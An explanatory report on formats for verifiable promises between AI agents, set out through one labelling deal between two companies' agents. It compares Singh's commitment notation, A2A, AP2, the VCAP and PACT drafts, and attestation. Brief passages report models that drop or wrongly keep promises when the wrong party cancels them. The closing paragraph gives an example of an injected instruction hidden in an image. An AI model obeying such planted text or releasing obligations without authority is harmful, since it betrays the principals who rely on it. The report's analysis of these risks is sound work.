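# Who sets the formats AI agents use to make verifiable commitments to one another

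## What a verifiable commitment between agents is

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as buying, negotiating or handing out work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop, in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. When agents of different principals hire and pay one another, each side needs promises it can rely on. A commitment is a promise by one party to another that something will happen or be true, possibly on a condition. It is verifiable if the other party can check, without taking the promiser's word, that it exists, what its terms are and whether the promiser kept it.

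For example, one company runs agent A, which buys training data, and another runs agent B, which sells labelling. B promises A 10,000 labelled images by Friday, at 95 per cent accuracy, for 400 euros.

Before the job starts, A can check who sent the offer, provided B signed it with a cryptographic key that A can connect to B's company. A can also look up B's earlier jobs and ask for proof that B has free capacity. Attestation, which is signed evidence about a system, such as what software it runs on what hardware, could show that B runs the labelling program it advertises. None of these checks shows that the labels will arrive. During the week, A can count partial deliveries and relabel a few pictures from each. On Friday, A can count the files and check when they arrived.

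Accuracy is harder to check, because relabelling all 10,000 images would mean doing the job again, so A has to sample. Suppose A draws 400 images at random, pays a careful person to relabel them, and rejects the batch if more than 30 of B's labels are wrong. A batch that is 95 per cent accurate will show about 20 errors and fail roughly one time in a hundred. A batch that is 90 per cent accurate will show about 40 errors and pass about one time in twenty. A batch that is 94 per cent accurate falls short of what B promised but still passes about nine times in ten. For A to be able to check B's promise of "95 per cent accuracy", the two have to restate it as a test, such as "at most 30 errors in 400 images drawn at random".

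For software to run such checks, both agents need the same written form of the promise. A protocol specifies which messages the agents exchange, in what order and in what format. A commitment format defines the promise's fields, what each field means, and how to encode the promise. A standard is a published specification that many parties follow, whether or not an official body adopted it. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, gives the example of a price quote, which reports the last known trade when it comes from a stockbroker but is usually an offer to sell when it comes from a merchant. Unless they also share the field's meaning, two programs could both use a field named "quote" and disagree about whether a quote is a promise.

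### Identity, authority and commitment

B's signature on the offer establishes only B's identity. An agent's authority is what its principal has allowed it to do, and a mandate is the signed record of that authority. The commitment is what one side now owes the other.

A promise and the authority to make it can easily exist separately. If B's company lets B sell at most 5,000 labels a week and B signs for 10,000, the signature is genuine and the terms are clear, but B had no authority to agree to them. If A holds a mandate to spend up to 500 euros on labelling, A has real authority but hasn't promised anyone anything, so B cannot use the mandate to claim 400 euros.

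Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, examine a harder case, in which an airline's agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Their paper is a design study, not a report on a deployed commercial system, but its distinctions apply here too. They point out that verifying a record ties it to an account's key but does not establish that the account holder may bind an organisation. A valid mandate also does not establish that a later acceptance refers to the approved version of the offer. In the image job, B might offer 95 per cent and A's principal might approve. If B then revised the figure to 92 and A accepted, every signature would verify even though nobody at A's company had agreed to 92.

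They propose that an acceptance cite the offer by an identifier computed from its exact text, so that changing the terms changes the identifier. They say the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) leaves commercial terms and organisational authority to the application, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies mandates.

### Why the power to bind oneself can help

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why B's company might want a promise it cannot break. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the image job, A cooperates by paying for good work, and B cooperates by labelling carefully.

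If A cooperates, B gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If A defects, B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B does better by defecting in both cases. The same is true for A, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Saying "I will cooperate" doesn't change any of these numbers.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites this point and adds that a commitment has value only if the other side believes it will hold. It also matters which options one gives up. If B binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, A's best reply is to defect, and B gets 0, which is worse than where it started. If B instead binds itself to the rule "cooperate if A cooperates, otherwise defect", and A can check that rule before choosing, A gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.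 A therefore cooperates, and B gains 2 by giving up the chance to cheat.

A deposit can also encourage cooperation. Suppose each player gives 3 to a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − 3 = 2, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 3 = −2, while cooperating yields 0. Any deposit above 2 makes cooperating the better choice in both cases. Both devices fail without verification. The conditional rule helps only if A can read it and knows that B cannot swap it for another, and the deposit helps only if the third party can detect defection.

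### Singh's notation and the life of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems worked out a notation for such promises in the 1990s. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p): a debtor x owes a creditor y the condition p, within a group G whose norms apply and which hears disputes between the two. A later form, which Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, use, leaves out the group and makes the promise conditional:

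C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to bringing about the result if the condition becomes true. (Their own words for the last two terms are "antecedent" and "consequent".)

Filling this in for the image job takes some care. The obvious attempt makes payment the condition of B's promise, and adds a second promise in which A pays if B delivers. The second one is necessary, because a merchant's commitment to supply a coffee for 9 dollars, to use an example from Telang and colleagues, does not commit any customer to buy it. But now each promise falls due only once the other side has moved. If both agents wait until Saturday, neither has broken anything. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met, offers a way out:

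C(B's company, A's company, 400 euros in escrow by Tuesday noon, 10,000 labelled images by Friday 17:00 with at most 30 errors in a random 400)

B's offer on Monday creates the commitment, which is conditional at first. If no money is in escrow by Tuesday noon, it expires and nobody is at fault. If the money arrives in time, the commitment becomes "detached", and B now owes the images outright. Singh shows this in his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019) by replacing the condition with a T for "true". Telang and colleagues count a commitment as active in both its conditional and its detached state. B fulfils the commitment by delivering the images on time and violates it if they haven't arrived by Friday evening.

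Either party can end the commitment early. A, as creditor, may release B at any point while the commitment is active, and no one is at fault. B, as debtor, may cancel without violating the commitment only before the money arrives. If B cancels on Wednesday, with 400 euros already in escrow, Telang and colleagues class that as a violation, exactly as if B had missed the deadline.

Software can work out these states from a log of messages. *Tosca* (2017) describes a small language for the purpose, Cupid, and illustrates it with a purchase: a quote creates the commitment, payment within ten units of time detaches it, and shipment within five units of the payment discharges it. Adapted to the image job, with time in hours and the offer on Monday at noon, the specification would read:

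```
commitment Labelling B to A
create offer
detach escrow[, offer + 24]
discharge deliver[, offer + 101]
```

If both agents have the same four lines and the same log, they should agree on whether B is waiting, in debt, finished or in breach.

### The fields a record needs

The notation gives the parties, the condition and the result. Asking how each change of state could go wrong shows what else the record needs.

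| Field | In the image job | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | B's company owes A's company; agents B and A sign for them | A has a valid signature and nobody to claim from |
| Condition | 400 euros in escrow by Tuesday noon | Nobody can tell whether B owes anything yet |
| Result | 10,000 labelled images | B can deliver something else and call it done |
| Deadline | Friday 17:00 by the escrow service's clock | B is always late and never in breach |
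| Evidence | File count, time of receipt, errors in a random 400 | Each side measures accuracy its own way |
| Remedy | Refund from escrow, plus B's deposit | Breaking the promise costs B little |
| Judge | A testing service that both sides name in advance | Each side rules in its own favour |

The deadline makes it possible to prove a breach. "B has delivered the images" may be false on Wednesday and become true later, so its being false doesn't prove a breach. "B has delivered the images by Friday 17:00" becomes permanently false at 17:01 if B hasn't delivered them, and Telang and colleagues define violation by that change. Naming the clock matters because messages take time to travel. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, describe a customer whose record of events shows that the merchant owes it goods, while the merchant's record shows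 no debt. An escrow payment that leaves A at 11:59 and arrives at 12:01 would produce that disagreement.

The four-part notation does not include a remedy or a judge. Telang and colleagues deliberately leave penalties out and assign them to the organisation within which the parties deal, such as an online marketplace that closes the account of a buyer who does not pay. Singh's group G had that role in the 1999 version. This is reasonable inside a marketplace but less helpful to two agents that meet on the open internet, where, as Reid and colleagues observe, no central authority governs the encounter. There, the commitment has no judge or penalty unless the record specifies them.

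The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose another customer offers B 550 euros for the same week's work. If the only penalty is a refund, B's company gains 150 euros by breaking the commitment. A deposit has to exceed 150 euros to remove that incentive.

Current models handle the parties field badly. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put six language models into a scripted workplace chat. Each model had promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, and then somebody cancelled. Under the experiment's rule, only that colleague, or someone authorised by the colleague or the operator's policy, could release the promise. When the colleague personally cancelled, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol,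 made the opposite mistake. With no policy to guide them, they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs respectively when an uninvolved peer cancelled it directly.

Keeping a written ledger of commitments stopped the first error in four of the five models that tried it. gpt-6-luna's accuracy was 49 per cent with only a one-paragraph policy on who may release a promise, and 83 per cent when it also kept the ledger. The test was set in one team's chat channel, so the rates may not transfer to deals between companies. Still, an agent may lose track of whom it owes, or whether it still owes anything, which is a good reason to record the state of a commitment outside the model.

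### Why KQML and FIPA ACL failed the test

Standard languages for agents existed long before agents used language models. A research effort funded by the US government produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, followed with its own agent communication language, FIPA ACL. Both languages sorted messages into types, such as telling and asking, and defined the types by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved.

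In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin compare how FIPA ACL and KQML define the act of telling another agent something. Under FIPA ACL, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the statement, does not think the receiver already has a view on whether it is true, and intends the receiver to come to believe it. KQML's "tell" requires the sender to believe the statement and to know that the receiver wants the information.

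Suppose B informs A on Thursday that all 10,000 images are ready. A can count the images, but whether B used the language correctly depends on what B believed, which A cannot find out. If half the images are missing, B may have lied, which breaks the standard, or made an honest mistake, which does not, and A cannot tell which happened.

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, turned this complaint into the criterion that an independent observer should be able to determine whether an agent conforms. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argued that nobody could verify that a program respected FIPA-style mental states, because nobody knew how to attribute such states to programs. He added that neither the original KQML nor FIPA ACL had a message type for making a promise. His own experimental language did, and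 it defined what an agent "knows" by the states its program can be in, so that someone with access to the program could prove conformance. This is an advance in principle, but it does little for A, since B's company is unlikely to give a customer its source code.

Singh's objection is more basic, because it would hold even if A could read B's mind. He argues that a commitment exists regardless of what either side believes or intends. His example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has committed itself to all 120 passengers, though it plainly has no goal of boarding them all. A passenger left at the gate has a claim because of the ticket, whatever the airline privately expected about no-shows. The same would be true of a labelling company that sells more jobs than it can finish, trusting that some customers will withdraw.

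Defenders of the older languages mostly replied that these objections mattered less than the critics supposed. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that questions of semantics had "monopolized the debate" at the expense of practical ones. Labrou and Finin wrote that semantics was the least important concern in building an agent system. They blamed agents' failure to work together on incompatible naming schemes, the lack of any running registry where a new agent could sign up, and small differences in how each implementation handled messages. Many programmers' agents had no explicit beliefs or intentions anyway. For predictable behaviour, Labrou and Finin looked to conversation protocols, which are agreed sequences of messages for a task such as an auction. These protocols concern an agent's observable behaviour, though Labrou and Finin avoided calling them a conformance test.

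Two agents must be able to parse each other's messages before they can make commitments to one another. But if they agree only on a sequence of offer, acceptance and delivery notice, agent A can check only that agent B sent the right message at the right time. Chopra and colleagues give the example of two banks settling a trade. A bare message sequence leaves out that settlement discharges what the banks owed each other, which is the reason they settle.

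By then researchers had largely settled the argument. The nine who wrote that 2013 paper held quite different views, but they agreed that FIPA ACL's semantics did not suit open settings and that commitment was an important concept for replacing it. Two of them, Jones and Artikis, doubted that commitment would be enough by itself. The group also admitted that the field's advances had had only a limited impact. Singh drew the most radical conclusion, that researchers should give up on a general-purpose language for agents. He thought different communities would need their own standards, and that researchers would do better to develop a rigorous way for communities to write them.

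## What today's formats let one agent promise another

In late 2026, A and B would probably use A2A to discuss the labelling job and AP2 to show that A is authorized to pay for it. Neither format has a field in which B promises to deliver the labels. Two individual drafts, VCAP and PACT, are meant to add that promise, but both are vague about what happens if B delivers nothing.

### Giving B the job over A2A

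Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, standardises four kinds of object, which Ghumare (2026) explains for programmers in *A2A v1.0*. An Agent Card describes an agent and where to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. When agent A gives agent B a task, A sees B's card, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through, but not B's tools, memory or plans.

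B's company publishes its card at a fixed web address. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the data fields, a card must include a name, a description and a list of skills. Naming the company behind the agent is optional. Each skill has a name, a description and tags, and represents behaviours the agent "is likely to succeed at". There is no field for price, capacity or accuracy, so B can write "10,000 images a week at 95 per cent accuracy" only as free text in a description.

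B can also sign the card. Its software first puts the card into a canonical form, with the fields in a set order and no spare spaces, so that A checks the signature against exactly the text B signed. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since then. This guards against an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where customers send their work. But even a genuine card only advertises B's services, and A still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the job.

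A then sends B a message ordering 10,000 images by Friday 17:00, with at most 30 errors in a random sample of 400, for 400 euros. By default, B's server would reply only once the task had ended or paused. The job takes days, so A asks for an immediate reply. That reply might show a task in the state "submitted", which means B has received and acknowledged it. When B starts, the state becomes "working". The task can then end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or pause if B needs more information or permission.

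A2A has no task state that means "accepted". The nearest thing is the absence of a rejection, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an agent to reject a task at the start or "later once an agent has determined it can't or won't proceed". B could therefore take the job on Monday, work until Thursday, receive the rival offer of 550 euros and mark A's task as rejected without violating A2A. Accepting a task doesn't bind B, and it doesn't bind A either, since a task has no price field and A may ask to cancel at any time before the task ends (though B's server might not manage to stop the work).

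A2A's task states also omit distinctions that matter for a commitment. In the notation of Telang and colleagues, B may cancel freely before the money is in escrow but commits a violation by cancelling afterwards. A2A labels both cancellations "rejected". B itself also reports the task as "completed". If A then finds 45 errors in its sample, it has to object in a new task that refers to the old one, because a message to a finished task returns an error.

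Proving later what B agreed to would be even harder. B's server decides which messages to keep in the task's history, which may not include messages sent before the task existed, when B would have offered 95 per cent accuracy. The A2A Protocol specification forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. Messages also have no signature field, so A's own saved copy would prove little to an outsider.

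A2A is meant to let one closed system hand work to another, so none of this is really a defect. The A2A Protocol specification treats agents as ordinary business applications, keeps identity out of its messages, and leaves each server to decide what an authenticated client may do. Two companies can sign a framework contract under which "submitted" counts as acceptance, and that contract would bind B. But an agent that meets B for the first time has no such contract.

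Missing fields officially go in an extension. Suppose several labelling companies published one with fields for a deadline and an error limit. B would list the extension on its card, and A would name it in the request and attach the data. If A asks for a version that B does not support, B's server should ignore the extension and carry on, unless B's card marks it as required. A's order could then become a task without its deadline or error limit. A therefore has to read B's card before ordering, and shouldn't take the state "working" as evidence that B understood the terms.

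### Showing that A may pay

AP2 deals with authority to spend money. Version 0.2, of April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate authorises a purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the payment for it. Each can be open, which sets limits in advance, or closed, which covers one finished order. According to the company Eco, the limits in an open mandate can include permitted sellers and items, a budget, and ranges of amounts and dates.

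If a manager at A's company is at her desk when the order is ready, she can approve the closed mandates herself. AP2's *Flow Examples* also cover the case where she is away. She then approves two open mandates in advance, on Monday morning. The first allows A to buy image labels from B's company or either of two rivals, and the second allows A to spend up to 500 euros by Friday. She approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model, and signs both with her key. In another arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs for her. Each mandate contains A's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without A's private key.

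A settles the order with B, and B's company signs a checkout, a record of what A is buying and at what price. A computes the checkout's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A writes the hash into two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The credential provider, the company that supplies the payment credentials, receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks that 400 euros is within the limit, and issues a payment token. A passes the token and both checkout mandates to B's company.

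AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the seller to check these mandates in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of its business. B's company checks that the manager's key signed the open mandate, that the open mandate names A's key, and that A's key signed the closed mandate. It also checks that the closed mandate contains the hash of the checkout B's company wrote, and that the order falls within every limit in the open mandate. If B's company raised the price to 420 euros after A had signed, the hashes would no longer match. If B's company cannot tell whether the order meets some limit, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the order in person. A should disclose only the limits needed for each check, so B's company needn't learn that A could have paid 500 euros.

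The seller's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same order, and the two of them send back signed receipts.

This establishes that A is allowed to pay B's company 400 euros for this order. It doesn't make either agent promise anything, even once the mandates are closed. If the credential provider refused to issue the token, nothing in AP2 would entitle B's company to the 400 euros.

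The checkout that B's company signs is the closest thing to a promise. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an order format that AP2 fits into, the checkout mandate contains the seller's full signed checkout, so the buyer's signature also covers the seller's. That would prevent the switch from 95 to 92 per cent accuracy if the checkout includes that figure. But AP2 does not define what the checkout contains. It has no state for late or faulty delivery, and its receipts record only whether the seller accepted the order and whether the payment went through. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what each side saw, but the specification does not cover how to decide who is right. It also does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

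Developers can define new kinds of limit for open mandates, such as "buy only labels that the seller offers at 95 per cent accuracy or better". That would restrict what A may buy, but it wouldn't oblige B to deliver labels of that accuracy. When someone buys shoes, the shop's terms, consumer law and card refunds provide most of the missing protection. Two agents that have just met to arrange a custom job have less protection of this kind.

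Even the proof of authority depends partly on A following the rules. Once A has presented its open mandates to one seller, it must not present them again unless that seller rejects them. If A broke this rule and placed 400-euro orders with two sellers on a budget of 500, B's company would see only its own order and find nothing wrong. The credential provider is better placed to notice, because it receives both payment mandates.

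Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, belongs to the same layer. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog treats it as a companion to AP2 that also covers what a user has authorised. It has the same limit, because a record of what A's company authorised does not oblige B to deliver anything.

### Holding the money until a check passes

Stone (2026), in *VCAP*, proposes a format for the part that A2A and AP2 leave out. The name stands for Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols. A marketplace holds the buyer's money and pays the seller when an independent verifier confirms delivery. The draft has twelve steps, which in the image job would run as follows:

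1. A sends the marketplace a request that names B, describes the work, offers 380 euros and sets a deadline of Friday 17:00.
2. The marketplace forwards the request to B.
3. B counters with 400 euros. (It could also accept or refuse.)
4. The marketplace passes B's terms to A.
5. A accepts.
6. The marketplace puts a hold on 400 euros of A's money.
7. The marketplace opens a service agreement, and B starts work.
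8. On Friday, B sends a delivery message with links to the files.
9. The marketplace asks the verifier to check them.
10. The verifier relabels 400 random images and counts the errors. It returns a pass or a fail, a log of its steps, a hash of its evidence and its signature.
11. The marketplace pays B after a pass or refunds A after a fail.
12. A receives a settlement receipt that includes the verifier's hash and signature.

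This is much closer to what A needs, but A still has to rely on the marketplace's records as evidence of the promise. Stone requires a signature from the verifier, but the request, the counter-offer and the acceptance have no signature field, and agents do not have to prove their identity with a key. The verifier signs an identifier for the negotiation that stays the same when the terms change. If B's last counter-offer had lowered the accuracy from 95 to 92 per cent, the verifier's signature would not show which figure A had accepted.

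The standard fields for the check suit web pages: an address, the part of the page to read, and text that should appear there. A's limit of 30 errors would have to go into a custom field, which works only if the verifier can interpret it. The default limit for a check is 30 minutes, but relabelling 400 images at 20 seconds each takes about two hours and 13 minutes. Unless the marketplace raises the limit, the check times out and the money stays on hold until a human reviewer decides. B's delivery message can also contain a flag that skips the automatic check, and a marketplace that honoured it would pay B based only on B's claim to have done the work.

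The draft is weakest where B fails to deliver. The deadline is optional, and missing it triggers nothing. Either party may cancel the agreement before delivery, and B posts no deposit, so B could leave on Wednesday for the 550-euro job without losing any money. A's refund depends on a failed check or, if the check times out, on the reviewer's decision. But the check begins only when B delivers, so if B goes silent, nothing in the draft returns A's 400 euros. Sellers who never deliver are not unusual. A real marketplace would presumably step in, but two marketplaces might handle the case differently.

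### Bids, bonds and subcontractors

*PACT* (Propose, Agree, Complete, Trust; Sharma, 2026) does without the marketplace. It is a modern version of the Contract Net, which R. G. Smith published in 1980. In the Contract Net, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the program that announced the task awards the job.

A announces the labelling job with a maximum price of 450 euros, a deadline and a method of checking. Sellers first send only hashes of their bids and reveal the bids after bidding closes, so nobody can adjust a bid in response to a rival's. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price. If the job would cost B 380 euros, B bids 380 and its closest rival bids 400, B wins and receives 400. B would have received the same 400 if it had bid 350, and would have lost the job and a profit of 20 euros if it had bid 410, so it may as well bid its true cost. Sharma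 advises against the open haggling that Stone allows, because one agent could persuade the other to accept worse terms or slip instructions into its model.

A and B then both sign a contract. Simplified, it would read:

```
type:          VerifiableTaskContract
parties:       buyer A's company, seller B's company
task:          hash of the task description; deadline Friday 17:00
price:         400 EUR, in escrow
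verification:  jury; hash of the acceptance test; arbiter: testing service
liability:     seller's bond 160 EUR
challenge:     window of 172,800 seconds (two days)
signatures:    A, B
```

The task description and the test are sent separately. Each side must check both against the hashes before signing, and keep copies. This prevents a late change from 95 per cent to 92. If the description and the test conflict, the test takes precedence. A batch that is 94 per cent accurate passes A's test about nine times in ten, and when it passes, B has kept the contract, even if the description requires 95 per cent.

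On Friday, a facilitator, a service with no discretion over the outcome, pays B as soon as the labels arrive. A then has two days to challenge them, and to do so it must put down a stake, which it loses if the challenge fails. In Stone, B waits for its money until the check is over, whereas in Sharma, B gets paid first and A has to catch bad work afterwards. If A's challenge succeeds, the facilitator takes B's bond and reverses the payment, but only if the payment is "unspent", so A could lose its money if B's company has already moved it.

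The facilitator uses the bond to cover A's checking costs, adds a small, capped bounty and sends the rest to a neutral recipient, so most of the bond may not go to A. If checking cost 60 euros and the bounty was 16, A would get 76 euros of the 160-euro bond. Sharma wants a bounty because people otherwise have no reason to keep checking, and a cap because a large bounty would make people race to claim it.

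A bond of 160 euros slightly outweighs the extra 150 that B could earn from the other customer, but only if B loses it for walking away, and the draft is unclear about whether it would. The draft has four methods of checking: running the work again, attestation from secure hardware, a mathematical proof that a given model produced the output, and a jury. For the first three, a valid challenge has to show that something is wrong with the delivered work or its proof, which doesn't obviously cover work that never arrives. A jury could cover it if A writes the deadline into the jury's instructions. A winning bidder could also refuse to sign the contract. The draft sets no penalty for that, and the seller posts its bond only after signing, although Sharma wants agents to be able to obtain "a binding, priced commitment".

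PACT also has rules on liability when a seller subcontracts. Suppose B passes 4,000 of the images to a third agent, C, under a second contract that names the first as its parent. C's deadline cannot be later than B's. If C's labels fail, C's bond of, say, 50 euros is used first, and if that is too little to pay for fixing A's job, B's 160 euros are also at risk. A deals only with B, and B knows in advance how much it is risking by hiring C. But most of a lost bond goes to a neutral recipient, so it is hard to see how C's bond could pay for fixing A's job, and Sharma doesn't explain this.

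No standards body has adopted either draft, and neither has a field for the law that governs the deal. The American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger have proposed the Legal Context Protocol to fill that gap. It aims to attach terms, a jurisdiction and a means of recourse to agents' agreements. In the image job, it could give A a forum for claiming a loss that the bond does not cover.

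### Three hotels and one budget

The formats so far describe a deal between two parties. Eberhardt and Habiba used a case with an airline and three hotels to ask whether agents from several companies would do better with one shared record of their dealings. They built Talea, software that stores agents' messages as signed records on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Talea carries out tasks over A2A. Its messaging part runs in a test environment, but its commercial controls exist only as a design, and the figures in the case are illustrative.

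The airline needs 300 rooms and has 200,000 UAE dirhams. The first hotel offers 120 rooms at 640 dirhams each, then lowers its price to 600. The second offers 100 rooms at 580, and the third offers 80 at 650. Before it accepts an offer, the airline sets aside the full price in its own accounts. The first two bookings take 72,000 and 58,000 dirhams, leaving 70,000 for the third, which costs 52,000. Each hotel sets aside the rooms before it confirms. If a confirmation hasn't arrived by the deadline, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel may have confirmed in time and its message may still be on the way.

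Eberhardt and Habiba tested these rules in a small computer model of two deals and found no violation in any state the model could reach. When they removed the budget check, the airline could overspend. When they let the airline release the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could end up with no money to pay for it. These results support the rules as written, but not yet any working system.

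Their main finding is that confidentiality limits each hotel's view of the "shared" record to its own deal with the airline. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price. Each hotel therefore has the same evidence it would have from signed messages exchanged directly with the airline, and only the airline can connect all three deals. Better access controls would not change this, because the restriction is commercial, not technical. A shared record thus adds little to a well-designed two-party one for a buyer with competing sellers. It might still benefit companies that cooperate on one deal and agree to share its record, or the airline's own auditors, but Eberhardt and Habiba leave both questions open.

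They also found that a valid message can leak a secret. The airline asks the first hotel for a price of 560 dirhams because the second has offered 580, so the figure reveals something about the second hotel's offer. In a simpler test, they set the number of rooms requested to 20 plus a secret digit, 0 or 1. Both 20 and 21 passed every format check, and the recipient could work out the digit from either. Checking that each field contains a permitted value cannot prevent this. One remedy they suggest is a sealed-bid tender with rules announced in advance, which Sharma's draft uses to set the price.

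### The formats against the seven fields

| Field | A2A 1.0 | AP2 0.2 | VCAP (draft) | PACT (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | B's card may name its company; the task names nobody | Signatures of the manager, A and B's company | Identifiers for A and B; keys optional | Identifiers and signatures of both |
| Condition (400 euros in escrow by Tuesday noon) | None | Limits on what A may buy; no escrow | Escrow, but no date for paying in | Escrow, but no date for paying in |
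| Result (10,000 labels) | Free text or data in a message | Items in the seller's signed checkout | Free-text description | Description fixed by a hash that both sign |
| Deadline (Friday 17:00) | None | Expiry date for the mandate, none for delivery | Optional; missing it triggers nothing | Required; penalty for non-delivery unclear |
| Evidence (at most 30 errors in 400) | B's own report that it has finished | Receipts for order and payment, not for delivery | Verifier's signed pass or fail; error limit in a custom field | Acceptance test fixed by a hash that both sign |
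| Remedy | None | None | Refund from escrow; no deposit from B | Reversal of unspent payment and loss of B's bond |
| Judge | None | None | Verifier, then a human reviewer | Set by the method of checking; named arbiter for a jury |

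## How a promise is checked, and whose keys the check relies on

Every check in these formats ends at a key that somebody has to trust. When A verifies B's signature, it relies on whoever told it that the key belongs to B's company. When a testing service signs a pass, A relies on the testing service. The key or organisation where a chain of checks ends is its root of trust. A can learn more about what B will do or has done by using stronger checks than a signature, but most of them add another party that A must trust.

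### Signatures and credentials

B signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature on the offer shows that somebody with access to B's private key signed exactly that text. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a key doesn't establish who is operating an agent or whether the agent still runs the code its owner installed. An employee who left B's company with a copy of the key could keep signing offers. B's company could also swap its labelling program for a cheaper one, and its signatures would look the same.

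How easily a thief could copy the key depends on where B keeps it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security layer for existing agent protocols, distinguishes between an ordinary file that only one account may read, the operating system's key store, and secure hardware that the key never leaves. A cannot tell from a signature which of these B uses. There is also no settled practice for managing such keys. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists as open questions how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware, software or organisations.

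A credential adds a statement from a third party. Suppose a testing firm signs a statement that B's labels were 96 per cent accurate on average over its last ten jobs. B stores the statement and shows it to A, and A looks up the firm's public key and its list of withdrawn credentials in a registry. Lin and colleagues describe how B could reveal even less by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. B could then prove that its average was above 95 per cent without revealing the exact figure.

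The credential proves that the testing firm made the statement and has not withdrawn it. A still has to trust that the firm tested properly and that the registry lists the right key. Even if the 96 per cent figure is accurate, it describes past jobs, and B may use a weaker model for this one.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation addresses that last worry, because it lets A ask what software B's server is running. The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that publishes the internet's technical standards, issued in January 2023. In this document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the system under examination the attester, the service that examines its evidence the verifier, and the system that acts on the result the relying party. In the image job, B's server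 is the attester, a security firm could be the verifier, and A is the relying party. One version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and A passes it to B's server.
2. A protected component on the server computes hashes of the software. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, which measures the operating system's core, which can measure the labelling program.
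3. The component signs the hashes and the nonce with an attestation key, which the manufacturer arranged for the hardware to hold. The signed bundle is the evidence.
4. B's server sends the evidence to A, and A forwards it to the verifier without reading it.
5. The verifier checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that the nonce is the one it picked, and that the hashes match a list of known good values.
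6. The verifier signs a result, for example that B's server runs version 4.2 of the labelling program.
7. A decides whether that is good enough for a 400-euro job.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because A asks a third party about B, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employer. In their passport model, B gets the result and shows it to A and later customers. This avoids repeated checks, but every customer's software must be able to read the result. Only the verifier has to read the evidence, which often differs from one manufacturer to the next. Birkholz and several co-authors wrote in a 2026 draft, listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, that it would be unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence for itself.

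The result can also go out of date. The nonce shows that B's server signed the evidence after the verifier asked for it, but the hashes inside may date from when the server started. As Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, the server's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence. B could pass on Monday and run something else on Thursday, so A would have to ask again during the week.

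### What a known program leaves open

A learns most from knowing B's program when the program is short. If B runs the conditional rule from the prisoner's dilemma, A can read it and predict what B will do. The theory of program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another, depends on this kind of reading.

A language model is also a program, and a hash can cover its billions of numerical weights and its standing instructions. But nobody can tell from those weights whether the model will keep a promise. Its behaviour also depends on what it receives after the measurement. One of A's images might contain the words "label every picture in this batch as a cat", and an agent might obey even if its software matched every known good value. If B's agent sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, the hash covers only the program that sends them.

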